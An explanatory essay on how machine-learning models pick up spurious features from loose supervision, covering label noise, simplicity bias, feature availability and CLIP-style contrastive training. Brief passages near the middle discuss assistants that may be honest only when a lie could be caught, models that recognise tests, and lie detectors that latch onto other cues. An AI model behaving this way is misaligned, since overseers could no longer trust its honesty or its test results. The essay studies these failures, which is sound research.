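# Learning intended concepts from loosely correlated supervision

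## What it means for supervision to be loose

In machine learning, supervision is any information people give a program about the answers they want from it. The standard example is a label. A person labels each photograph in a collection "cow" or "camel", and a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Much of what current AI systems learn comes from less careful sources, such as captions that strangers typed under their own pictures, quick labels from people paid by the hundred, or a thumbs-up from a user in a hurry. These signals are only loosely related to what the designers want the program to learn, so it can match them very well while learning something else.

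The intended concept is the distinction or goal that the designers want the system to learn. It extends to cases that the training data does not cover, and problems start in those cases.

### Cows and grass

In a collection of cow photographs, nearly all the cows might be standing on grass. A version of this example appears in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows three photographs of cows beside the tags that a commercial image-tagging service returned. The service tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with 99 per cent confidence, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and no animal. Three photographs prove little, and the paper's main data come from wildlife cameras. A year later, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned the example into a thought experiment in which a network tells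 cows in green pastures from camels in deserts by the colour of the landscape.

Suppose the collection also includes many pictures of other things, few of them with grass, and that the captions serve as the labels. At least three rules fit the labels about equally well. The first labels a picture "cow" if it shows a cow-shaped animal, the second if it shows grass, and the third if a person captioning it would call it a cow. The rules give different labels to less typical photographs.

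| Photograph | Cow shape | Grass | What a captioner would call a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow grazing in a meadow | yes | yes | yes |
| Cow on a beach | yes | no | yes |
| Empty meadow | no | yes | no |
| Wedding party on a lawn, cow far behind the guests | yes | yes | no |
| Water buffalo in a pond, posted by a tourist | no | no | yes |

The captioner rule deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It matches the training data better than the intended concept because it also reproduces the captions on the wedding and the buffalo. More captions of the same kind can never be evidence against it, because it tracks whatever process produces the labels, including the captioners' habits and blind spots.

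A feature is any property of the input that a program can compute and use. The outline of the animal and the shape of its muzzle are core features because they belong to the intended concept. Grass is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but isn't part of what a cow is. Arjovsky and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one that appeared in past data but that nobody expects to last in the same form. Researchers also write of shortcuts, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour (after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner). *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) brings these terms together. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as near synonyms, with "shortcut" leaning towards features that a model easily comes to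 rely on. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the intended concept: for a program meant to find grazing land, grass would be the core feature and the cows would be spurious.

The usual check on a trained program, scoring it on photographs held back at random, can't catch the grass rule, because those photographs show the same sort of cows on the same sort of grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a smaller example, using pictures of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always smaller and in the other two corners. Shape, position and a count of white pixels all sort the pictures correctly, and nothing in the pictures shows which of these the experimenter had in mind. The rules give different answers only under distribution shift, a change between training and use in how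 often features occur or occur together, such as when the farm buys land by the sea and its cows are photographed on sand.

Loose signals can enter at several stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge general collection such as captioned images or web text. Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a smaller, more specific set, perhaps a few hundred photographs that a vet has labelled. Systems that act follow a policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation. Training pushes the policy to increase a reward, a number that scores the results. A farm drone's reward, for example, might be meant to go up by one whenever the drone finds a cow. If the reward in fact counts patches of grass, that is reward misspecification. The drone might also fly expertly to empty meadows even though the reward counts cows correctly, a failure called goal misgeneralization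 (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022).

### Five kinds of looseness

Loose supervision is a training signal that is wrong, incomplete, biased, rare or vague about the intended concept. These faults do quite different damage.

Random label error is the mildest form of loose supervision. Someone labelling photographs of cows occasionally hits the wrong key. Given the true label, these errors are independent of what the photograph shows, so they contain no pattern for a program to learn, and their effect tends to average out over enough examples.

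Omissions are harder to notice. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sports fan who captions a picture "at the game today!" rather than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". The paper traces this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, roughly that a speaker gives as much information as the listener needs and no more. Captioners therefore seldom count things or say which object is to the left of another, and they hardly ever mention what is absent. Because captioners in general share this habit, a larger set of captions has the same systematic gaps.

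Biased label error follows some feature of the input. A teacher who gives higher marks for neat handwriting makes this kind of error, and pupils can learn to write neatly in response. Similarly, labellers in a hurry may tick "cow" for any large brown shape in a field, horses included. A program that learns "large brown shape in a field" will then score better than one that learned what a cow is. This differs from the grass problem because the labels themselves favour the wrong rule. In the original collection, every label could be correct and the grass rule would still fit, because the cows were standing on grass.

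Supervision can be loose because it is rare, even when the feedback is accurate. There may be only four labelled photographs in a pile of a thousand. Or there may be plenty of labels, but only one example that separates the intended concept from what usually accompanies it, such as a cow on a beach.

Supervision can be loose because it is vague. If a diner sends a dish back with "it could be better", the cooks learn something true but have to guess whether the problem is the salt, the heat or the portion size. Similarly, a single caption, "our week on the farm", for an album of sixty pictures leaves a learner guessing which pictures show cows.

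Specialists usually sort weak supervision under fewer headings. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (2020) treats inaccurate, inexact and incomplete labels as the three axes of a cube. *Artificial Perceptual Learning* (2021) describes inexact labels as labels at a coarser scale than one would like, which is close to vagueness. But "inaccurate" covers both the clerk and the teacher, and "incomplete" covers both labels that are merely few and information that is missing for a reason. The reason matters because, according to *Weakly Supervised Learning Creates a Fusion of Modeling Cultures* (2021), most methods for learning from partly labelled data assume that labels go missing completely at random, and when that assumption fails they can do worse than training on the labelled part alone.

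Real signals combine these kinds of looseness. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is rare, because few users leave ratings, and vague, because it does not identify which sentence the user liked. It may well be biased too, if users like a confident tone.

### Two hypotheses

There are two serious answers to whether loose supervision pushes a program towards the intended concept or away from it. Both start with the set of rules that a network could learn and that do about as well as any other on the training data. They differ on what happens to this set when the supervision is loose.

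According to the variety hypothesis, loose signals push the program towards broader concepts if they are varied enough that no single shortcut can predict them. For example, real cow pictures have captions like "Bessie took first prize", "milking at five again" and "why is she staring at me", and the presence of grass predicts almost none of that. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument more generally. Fewer internal representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so each added task rules some out, and the paper argues that what remains is a statistical model of the world behind the data. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) provides some support from controlled experiments, but warns that certain "divergent" tasks do harm when a model later has to learn new items.

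Arjovsky and colleagues show how differences between environments could expose grass as a spurious cue. In one country, 80 per cent of cow pictures contain grass, and in another, 90 per cent do. Suppose each country's collection is half cows and half camels, and camels stand on grass in 20 per cent of their pictures in the first country and 10 per cent in the second. Then a picture with grass shows a cow 80 per cent of the time in the first country and 90 per cent in the second, while a picture with a cow's shape shows a cow every time in both. Their method looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. It works only if the spurious links vary between environments and the real ones stay the same, a condition that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes explicit.

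*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) goes further and argues that one country is enough. If grass appears in only 80 per cent of the cow pictures, it cannot be what "cow" means, because the cow itself should appear in all of them. I find this the clearest statement of the case for variety, but the paper acknowledges a problem: if some pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow, the same standard may also rule out the features of cows. The argument is therefore weakest when labels are wrong, which is one of the conditions it would need to handle.

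Parascandolo and colleagues also argue that varied training data rules out a single shortcut, but not necessarily a combination of shortcuts that each work on part of the data. Suppose a previous owner of two chess puzzle books drew arrows for the winning moves in one and wrote out the solutions by hand in the other. A reader could get through both by following the arrows and the handwriting, without learning chess, but would need chess to solve the puzzles in a third, unmarked book. Standard training can favour such a combination, they argue, because it averages the learning signal over all examples.

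The rival view, which could be called the leeway hypothesis, is that loose signals rule out fewer spurious rules. If someone draws an outline around every cow and the program must reproduce it, the grass rule fails. A tag on the whole picture doesn't rule it out, and a phrase like "Our week on the farm" also allows rules based on barns, mud or tractors. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give the general argument in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that score equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary choices, including the random numbers used to start training, then determine which predictor it returns, and the predictors can behave very differently in use.

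D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the best-scoring rule has to use the spurious feature. Their example is surgical ink. Doctors mark skin lesions that they judge suspicious, sometimes on evidence that is not in the photograph, so a program that ignores the ink is less accurate on the training data. With underspecification, the intended rule is still among the best-scoring rules, and a little extra information may be enough to identify it. With structural failure, the intended rule scores worse than one that uses the spurious feature, and more data of the same kind won't change that. Biased labels cause structural failure.

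Even if many rules fit the supervision, this does no harm when training reliably finds the intended one. Which rule it finds depends on the inductive bias, the assumptions built into the network's architecture, data, loss function and optimisation method. Networks tend to favour simple rules. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to lead large models towards a shared representation of reality, while Geirhos and colleagues see it as a reason why networks recognise cows by the grass around them. Both can be right, since detecting grass may be the simplest rule for one narrow task, while even the simplest account of ten thousand varied captions may require the concept of a cow.

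Varied sources can expose features that accompany the intended concept in only some of the sources, but not a habit that all the sources share. Kamath and colleagues argue that captioners share habits of omission, both within English and across languages. Huh and colleagues concede a version of this problem, since their mathematical argument strictly holds only when each kind of observation preserves all the information in the underlying events, and captions do not. They also acknowledge that a shortcut may work best for a system built for one special purpose.

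### How to tell whether a concept is holistic

A holistic concept is a learned concept that lets a program recognise the same thing across changes in appearance, context and medium, even without the things that usually appear with it. A test for the concept of a cow could show a cow on a beach, then swap the usual backgrounds by putting camels on grass and cows on sand. It should also include an empty meadow, because a program that finds a cow there has failed just as badly as one that misses the cow on the beach. The test should then change the medium to a pencil sketch, a bronze statue or a written description, and check whether the program still recognises the cow.

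D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that can help show which features a model relies on. A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some feature and compares the scores, for example on images of cows with and without grass. A shifted test uses a new dataset that differs from the training data in a known way. A contrastive test changes one thing in a single example, such as pasting the cow onto sand, and checks how the output changes. The contrastive test is the sharpest of the three because it isolates the effect of one change, which an average over a whole dataset can hide.

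Designers have to decide beforehand what the right answer is, which is harder than it sounds. Geirhos and colleagues make a well-defined intended solution one of their conditions for a good test. A forum post, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, gives the example of recognising forks. Material and viewing angle are irrelevant to being a fork, so a recogniser should ignore them. The number of tines is relevant, but people themselves may hesitate over a fork with two or six. The right answer can also depend on what the label is for, since a bronze cow counts as a cow in a sculpture catalogue but not in a milk forecast.

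Both results need interpretation. A program that passes on the beach may still rely on ear tags or fences, so a pass rules out only the correlated features that someone thought to remove. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim from animal psychology, that a score should not be credited to a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain it. A failure on pencil sketches may only mean that the program is bad at sketches, so it helps to check first whether it can recognise a sketched horse.

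For assistants, the correlated features are harder to see than grass. Developers train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, but *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about training on human preferences with methods such as DPO and RLHF, raises the possibility that an assistant instead tracks other features that accompanied those qualities in training. The discussion around *Broadening the training set for alignment* offers a good candidate, which is being honest when someone could catch a lie. A tester could try to separate this from honesty by asking questions where nobody could catch a lie. But if a question is odd enough, a capable model may take it for a test, and the tester will have replaced one correlated feature with another, the appearance of being tested.

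## How a network chooses among features that predict the label

A network that learns to label cow photographs could use the muzzle, the outline, the grass, or some mixture of them. The mixture depends partly on how strongly each feature correlates with the label and partly on how easily the network can compute it. Relabelling the photographs changes the correlations, but a meadow that fills most of the picture remains just as easy to detect.

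### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues call these two influences predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the labels in the training set, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input and use it. Changing one without affecting the other is hard in ordinary photographs, so the team generated artificial data in which they could set each separately.

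Each example starts from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for a spurious feature, which they call the shortcut. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, +1 or −1, and the feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which that guess is right. They held the core feature's predictivity at 90 per cent and varied the shortcut's between 50 and 90 per cent. To turn the two numbers into an input, they multiplied each by a scale factor, spread it across 100 input values in a random pattern, and added the two patterns. A larger scale factor makes the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity. In other runs they made the core feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network, so that a learner had to undo the scrambling first.

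Even an ideal classifier makes some use of the shortcut when the two features are correlated, so the team compared each trained network with the ideal classifier. They ran both on a grid of 900 combinations of the hidden numbers, including many where the two features point to different labels, and scored how much more closely the answers followed the shortcut than the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the ideal classifier's score. A bias of zero means the network uses the shortcut as much as the statistics justify.

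When both features predicted the label correctly 90 per cent of the time, an eight-layer network relied more on the one with the larger scale factor. When the shortcut's scale factor was large enough, the network relied more on the shortcut even if it was right less often. Deeper networks were more biased towards the feature with the larger scale factor on the same data. Linear models had very little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

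The same thing happened with pictures. The team drew a circle and a square whose colours stood for the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to predict the label. A circle with four times the area of the square biased the network towards the circle even when the square was more predictive. They then used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which the bird indicated the label 99 per cent of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or turning the background grey all made the networks rely more on the bird, without changing any labels.

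Nonlinearity matters because it gives larger features more influence. In a linear least-squares model, a feature that is ten times as large gets a tenth of the weight, so it contributes the same amount to the output. A ReLU, a common nonlinear unit, outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Its input is a mixture of all the features, so the largest feature mostly determines when the unit switches on, and smaller features can only adjust the output after that.

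Hermann and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their scale, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the feature's scale factor and *μ* is the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. *μ* is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90 per cent of the time and about 1.04 for one that is right 85 per cent of the time. By this formula, the network would be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's scale is more than about 1.24 times as large as the other's. The proof assumes tightly clustered data and approximates the ReLU, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the result establishes the direction of the bias but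 gives little information about its size.

### What training learns first

Simplicity bias is networks' preference for simple rules. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 demonstration by Harshay Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in every image. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks used only the digit, and swapping the photograph for another had no effect. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles all failed to change this. The 2026 paper reports using a spectral method to find networks that do use the photographs, so the photographs were learnable even though ordinary training ignored them.

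A network can learn a simple feature even when more complex ones predict the label better. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), networks learned from a few low-frequency cues (broad, smooth patterns of light and dark) although the many high-frequency cues in the fine texture were more predictive. The paper explains this as gradient starvation. Training adjusts each weight according to the errors that remain. Once the network can classify most cow pictures correctly from the grass, few errors remain, and training barely adjusts the weights that might have come to detect muzzles.

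*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) quantifies the speed difference. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is in effect a table that gives, for every pair of examples, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In an extremely wide network, this table barely changes during training, so the course of training can be solved mathematically. The table breaks down into independent patterns (eigenvectors), each with a size *λ* (its eigenvalue). With a squared-error loss, the remaining error along a pattern after time *t* is proportional to exp(−*ηλt*), where *η* is the learning rate. If the grass pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of the muzzle pattern, then by the time the muzzle error has halved, the grass error has fallen to about a thousandth of its initial value.

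For linear networks trained on clustered data, Lim and colleagues show that a pattern's eigenvalue grows with the share of the data in the corresponding cluster. Cows on grass make up most of the cow pictures, so training picks up their common features first. Speed alone wouldn't matter if the muzzle eventually caught up, but in their analysis the imbalance lasts after training has converged. When the centres of the clusters lie at right angles, the final weight on a cluster's direction has the size

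*πm* / (*v* + *πm*²),

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from the origin and *v* is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with *m* = 1, one holding 95 per cent of the data and the other 5 per cent. With no variance, both weights are 1 and the imbalance has no effect. With a variance of 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05.

Lim and colleagues use this result to question the earlier proof by Hermann and colleagues, which assumed very little variance. They also argue against the rival explanation that the usual cross-entropy loss causes shortcuts by pushing training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. A strong penalty on large outputs removes that pressure, but the boundary then moves to where squared error would put it, and it still depends on the shortcut.

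Their evidence from real images is weaker. They measured availability by how well a set of labels aligned with the kernel's largest patterns. In Waterbirds and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. But they chose the shortcut labels based on the trained networks' predictions, so some of that result was to be expected.

Linear networks have almost no shortcut bias in the analysis by Hermann and colleagues but a lasting preference for the larger cluster in the one by Lim and colleagues, because the two analyses use different baselines. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance on the shortcut beyond what an ideal classifier would show, whereas the formula from Lim and colleagues describes the best linear fit. On unbalanced, spread-out data, that fit favors the common case.

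Starvation can also help. Once the grass rule gets the ordinary pictures right, they contribute little to training, so any picture of a cow on a beach has a larger share of the influence. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this can be enough for capable models to overcome simplicity bias and learn the core feature. The training data must include some correctly labeled pictures of cows on beaches for this to work.

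### A strength for every feature

If availability is a property of the feature and the network, measuring it once for each feature should predict which feature the network will use in many different pairings. In 2026, researchers tried this with text. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, then gave it Spanish prose and English code, which it sorted by language. They repeated this for 663 pairings of 37 features, including capital letters, hedging, emotional tone, lying and flattery.

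In each contest they measured how strongly the model favoured one feature over the other on the mismatched passages, in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels). They then gave each feature a single number, its feature strength, which works much like a chess rating. They chose the strengths so that the difference between two features' strengths matched the measured margin as closely as possible. When they left out a pair and predicted its winner from the remaining pairs, they were right 92.4 per cent of the time. Since the two features in a pair predicted the training labels equally well, strength roughly measures availability.

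They also trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and there the reason for the ranking is easy to derive. Suppose one feature shifts the average activation by +**a** or −**a** and the other shifts it by +**b** or −**b**. The two training classes then sit at **a** + **b** and −**a** − **b**, and the probe points along **a** + **b**. A mismatched passage sits at **a** − **b**, and its score is

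(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|².

When two features both predict the label, a probe learns the one that moves the average activation further. Fine-tuning followed this rule much less closely. Some features that hardly move the average activation, such as a random string inserted once in the passage, did far better under fine-tuning than under probing.

Language and "leetspeak" (writing *e* as 3, *o* as 0 and so on) were among the strongest features. Lying, flattery, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A detector trained to find dishonest answers may therefore learn almost any other feature that sets the dishonest examples apart. Stating the intended distinction in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but barely moved the probe. Adding one type of mismatched passage to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature,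 got the other type right in 69 per cent of pairs. This fix failed systematically once the gap in strength passed about 12.7 in log-odds, mostly for features like lying.

A single strength number per feature does not fully predict what a model learns. The model sorted by mood after training on confident happy passages against hedged sad ones, but by confidence after training on confident sad passages against hedged happy ones. When two features had similar strengths, about 40 per cent of fine-tuning runs gave nearly every passage the same label and used neither feature. Language models wrote most of the test passages, and AI agents ran most of the experiments. The researcher who designed the experiments put the chance that the overall explanation is right at about 80 per cent.

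### Random errors and biased errors

So far every label has been correct. The effect of label errors is easier to see if we return to a linear model, where availability doesn't matter and the arithmetic is short.

Let the true label *y* be +1 for a cow and −1 for anything else, with equal numbers of each. Suppose the network can detect the animal's shape perfectly, so shape equals *y*. Grass is also +1 or −1, and it agrees with *y* in 80 per cent of pictures. Its correlation with *y* is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

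Suppose each label is flipped at random with probability *r*. The correlation between any feature and the label is the average of their product. A flip reverses the sign of the product, so the average is multiplied by (1 − *r*) − *r* = 1 − 2*r*. This holds for shape, grass and every other feature, because the flips don't depend on what is in the picture.

Least squares chooses the weights that bring the weighted sum of the features as close as possible to the label, in average squared error. For these two features, the weights solve

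*w*(shape) + 0.6 *w*(grass) = correlation of shape with the label,

0.6 *w*(shape) + *w*(grass) = correlation of grass with the label.

With 10 per cent random errors in the labels, shape and grass have correlations of 0.8 and 0.48 with the labels and least-squares weights of 0.8 and 0. With correct labels, the weights would be 1 and 0. Grass correlates with the labels only because it correlates with shape, so least squares gives it zero weight. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) proves more generally that flipping labels at random with probability *r* multiplies every least-squares weight by 1 − 2*r*. The ratios between the weights don't change, and the predicted labels don't change either if *r* is below one half.

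Weaker correlations take more examples to detect. The sampling error of an average over *n* examples is proportional to 1/√*n*. If the correlations are multiplied by 1 − 2*r*, the sampling error has to shrink by the same factor to keep them as easy to detect, so *n* must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*r*)². That means 1.6 times as many examples at a 10 per cent error rate, 4 times at 25 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent.

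The argument doesn't depend on least squares. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out a result that Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published in 1988. When a share *r* of the labels is wrong, a rule that is wrong on a share *R* of examples disagrees with the labels on a share *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*R*. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, the shape rule disagrees with 10 per cent of the labels and the grass rule with 26 per cent. Better rules still disagree with fewer labels, but by smaller margins, and the number of examples that guarantees a good choice again grows as 1/(1 − 2*r*)².

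Biased label errors affect the weights differently. Suppose a hurried labeller judges a random half of the pictures by shape and the other half by grass alone. Grass is misleading in 20 per cent of pictures and the labeller follows it in half of those, so 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, as before. But the label's correlation with shape is now the average of 1 and 0.6, which is 0.8, and its correlation with grass is also 0.8. The equations therefore give shape and grass a weight of 0.5 each.

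A cow on a beach now scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the model favours neither label. Both sets of labels are 90 per cent accurate, but a model learns shape from the first and an equal mixture of shape and grass from the second. More labels of the second kind would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. All the errors in the second set are on beach cows and empty meadows, and half of those pictures have the wrong label. A weaker model acting as labeller, or a person comparing two answers, can also make errors of this kind.

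Learning can tolerate some bias in the labels. If the labeller labels by the grass a fraction *q* of the time, the weights are 1 − *q* and *q*, and the cow on the beach still scores above zero when *q* is below one half. Manwani and Sastry prove similarly that the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is still the correct one if every kind of picture gets the right label more than half the time and the learner's options include a perfectly correct rule. The second condition is hard to meet because networks seldom detect the core feature perfectly.

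### When the core feature is hard to see

Cows turn away from the camera or stand behind hedges. Suppose the network's reading of the shape correlates only 0.8 with the truth, which means it is wrong in 10 per cent of pictures, and suppose these mistakes have nothing to do with the grass. The reading then correlates 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with the grass. With every label correct, the equations become

*w*(shape) + 0.48 *w*(grass) = 0.8,

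0.48 *w*(shape) + *w*(grass) = 0.6,

and the weights are about 0.67 and 0.28. Grass earns its weight honestly, since it helps in the pictures where the network misreads the shape. For pictures like those in training, this is the best linear prediction there is. It becomes a fault only under distribution shift.

| Case | Correct labels | Label's correlation with shape | Label's correlation with grass | Weights on shape and grass | Score for a clearly visible cow on a beach |
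|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 100% | 1 | 0.6 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Random errors | 90% | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 |
| Grass copied half the time | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Perfect labels, shape sometimes misread | 100% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 and 0.28 | about 0.4 |

The grass's weight of 0.28 is too small to override the shape's 0.67, but real photographs contain more than one spurious feature. If the pictures also include a barn and a fence, each as predictive as the grass and related to it only through the cows, the weight on shape drops to about 0.50 and each of the three spurious features gets about 0.21. Their combined weight of about 0.63 exceeds the shape's, so the model rejects a plainly visible cow on a beach. Better labels can't fix this, because every training label was already correct. Clearer pictures of cows would help, and so would training pictures in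 which barns and fences don't predict cows.

### Where the linear argument stops

Squared error is unusually robust to label noise. Manwani and Sastry give small examples in which even uniform random flips change the predictions of models trained with other losses, including the log loss that most classification networks use. Their log-loss example has three data points and a model whose only adjustable parameter is its threshold. Flipping each label 30 per cent of the time moves the threshold past one of the points. A more flexible model could have learned that each point's usual label appears 70 per cent of the time and still classified every point correctly, so the example is better evidence about rigid models than about large networks.

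Large networks have the opposite problem, since they can memorise. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) studies a linear classifier with far more inputs than examples, which can fit every training label, including wrong ones, by using irrelevant details of individual examples. If grass agrees with the true label in 99 per cent of 1,000 correctly labelled pictures, a classifier based on grass has to memorise 10 exceptions and one based on shape has to memorise none. With 10 per cent random label errors, the shape classifier has to memorise 100 examples and the grass classifier 108. The errors therefore reduce the advantage of shape from 10 examples to 8, and a 25 per cent error rate reduces it to 5.

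In general, the core feature's advantage is that it leaves *n*(1 − *γ*)(1 − 2*r*) fewer examples to memorise, where *γ* is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the truth. The factor 1 − 2*r* is the same as before, but it no longer cancels. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and Qiao and Low assume that using the core feature takes larger weights than using the spurious one. That difference in weights is fixed, while the advantage shrinks as *r* rises, so random errors can lead the network to use grass instead. Collecting more data increases the advantage again.

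In their simulations, too, a classifier that was nearly perfect on the minority examples when trained on clean labels got steadily worse as they added random label errors. With real photographs, flipping 10 per cent of the training labels lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group from 86.7 to 61.4 per cent on Waterbirds and from 88.1 to 63.1 per cent on CelebA. Some of that drop may be a general loss of accuracy rather than greater reliance on backgrounds. Models trained with the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, or with a similar one, memorised fewer label errors and did better on artificially coloured digits, but had no consistent advantage on the photographs.

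By contrast, *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that adding random label errors reduced reliance on spurious features. The result probably differs because the method draws new errors for every small batch of training examples. A picture that gets a wrong label on one pass will usually get the right one on the next, so there is no fixed error to memorise. The paper argues that label noise damages spurious correlations more easily than causal ones. That can't be the full explanation, since random flips shrink every correlation by the same factor. The paper also mentions that label noise has an effect like averaging many models, which seems the more plausible reason.

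*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason why the amount of data matters. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, counting both the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to correct its predictions on every example. As an invented example, suppose the grass rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 correction bits per example, while the shape rule takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1. The shape rule gives the shorter total description only when there are more than 2,500 examples. Random label errors narrow the gap in correction bits per example, so they should raise the number of examples at which the shape rule becomes shorter.

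Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits that each had a colour and a watermark. Networks relied on colour when training sets were small and switched to the digit's shape as the sets grew, at roughly the sizes the theory predicted. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across configurations. But when the watermarks predicted the label better than the shape did, networks given even more data switched to the watermarks, which were complicated to learn and useless in new environments.

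An obvious remedy is to give more weight to the examples that the easy rule gets wrong, but these include mislabelled examples as well as cows on beaches. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that methods which select examples with a high training loss pick up both. They find that label errors concentrated in minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, are much harder to deal with than errors spread evenly over all groups, even for an existing method designed for noisy labels. With two classes, this happens because a mislabelled waterbird on land is labelled "landbird", so it becomes another example that supports the background rule.

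Jo and colleagues propose an alternative that does not use the training loss. They weight each training example by how well it matches a small reference set in which the minority groups are well represented, and they report better accuracy on the worst-performing group under both kinds of error. The reference set needs correct labels and a record of which group each picture belongs to, so someone has to suspect that the background is a problem before the method can correct for it.

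## What contrastive training on web captions rewards

The networks in the previous section learned from one label per picture. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from web pictures and their captions. It was trained to match each picture with its caption, and detecting cows isn't enough to do that when several of the pictures show cows.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of *K* pictures and their captions. One network, the image encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second network, the text encoder, turns each caption into an embedding of the same length. The program measures how similar every picture's embedding is to every caption's, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. The results form a *K*-by-*K* table with the matched pairs on the diagonal. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal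 entries and lower the others.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, give a loss of this kind, which in slightly simpler notation is

L = −(1/2K) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ].

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, and τ is the temperature, a positive number that sets how much small differences in similarity count. The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for picture *i*, among all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right picture for caption *i*, among all the pictures. The loss averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so it approaches zero only when all of them approach 1.

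Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others. The right caption gets a probability of 67 per cent at a temperature of 0.1 and 87 per cent at 0.05.

Suppose a batch has eight captioned pictures, four of cows on grass and four of other things with no grass. Blind guessing gives a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. A network that detects only grass can narrow the choice to four captions, which lowers the loss to ln 4, about 1.39, the same loss a perfect cow detector would get. To get a lower loss, the network has to tell the four cows apart, using details that appear in both the pictures and the captions, such as a prize rosette or a newborn calf.

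After training, the model can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying pictures without labelled examples of the task. A user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and the model picks the class whose description is most similar to the picture.

### Telling one cow from another

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why multimodal contrastive models cope better with distribution shift than models trained on labels. To make the problem solvable, they assumed that a picture and its caption are both linear transformations of the same few hidden features, plus noise. The encoders are also linear, and the loss is the average similarity of mismatched pairs minus that of matched pairs, plus a penalty on large weights.

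The best encoders then multiply each feature of the picture by each feature of the caption and weight every product by the covariance of the two features, which is how strongly they varied together in training. If pictures with grass tend to have captions about cows, grass in a picture raises the picture's similarity to "cow".

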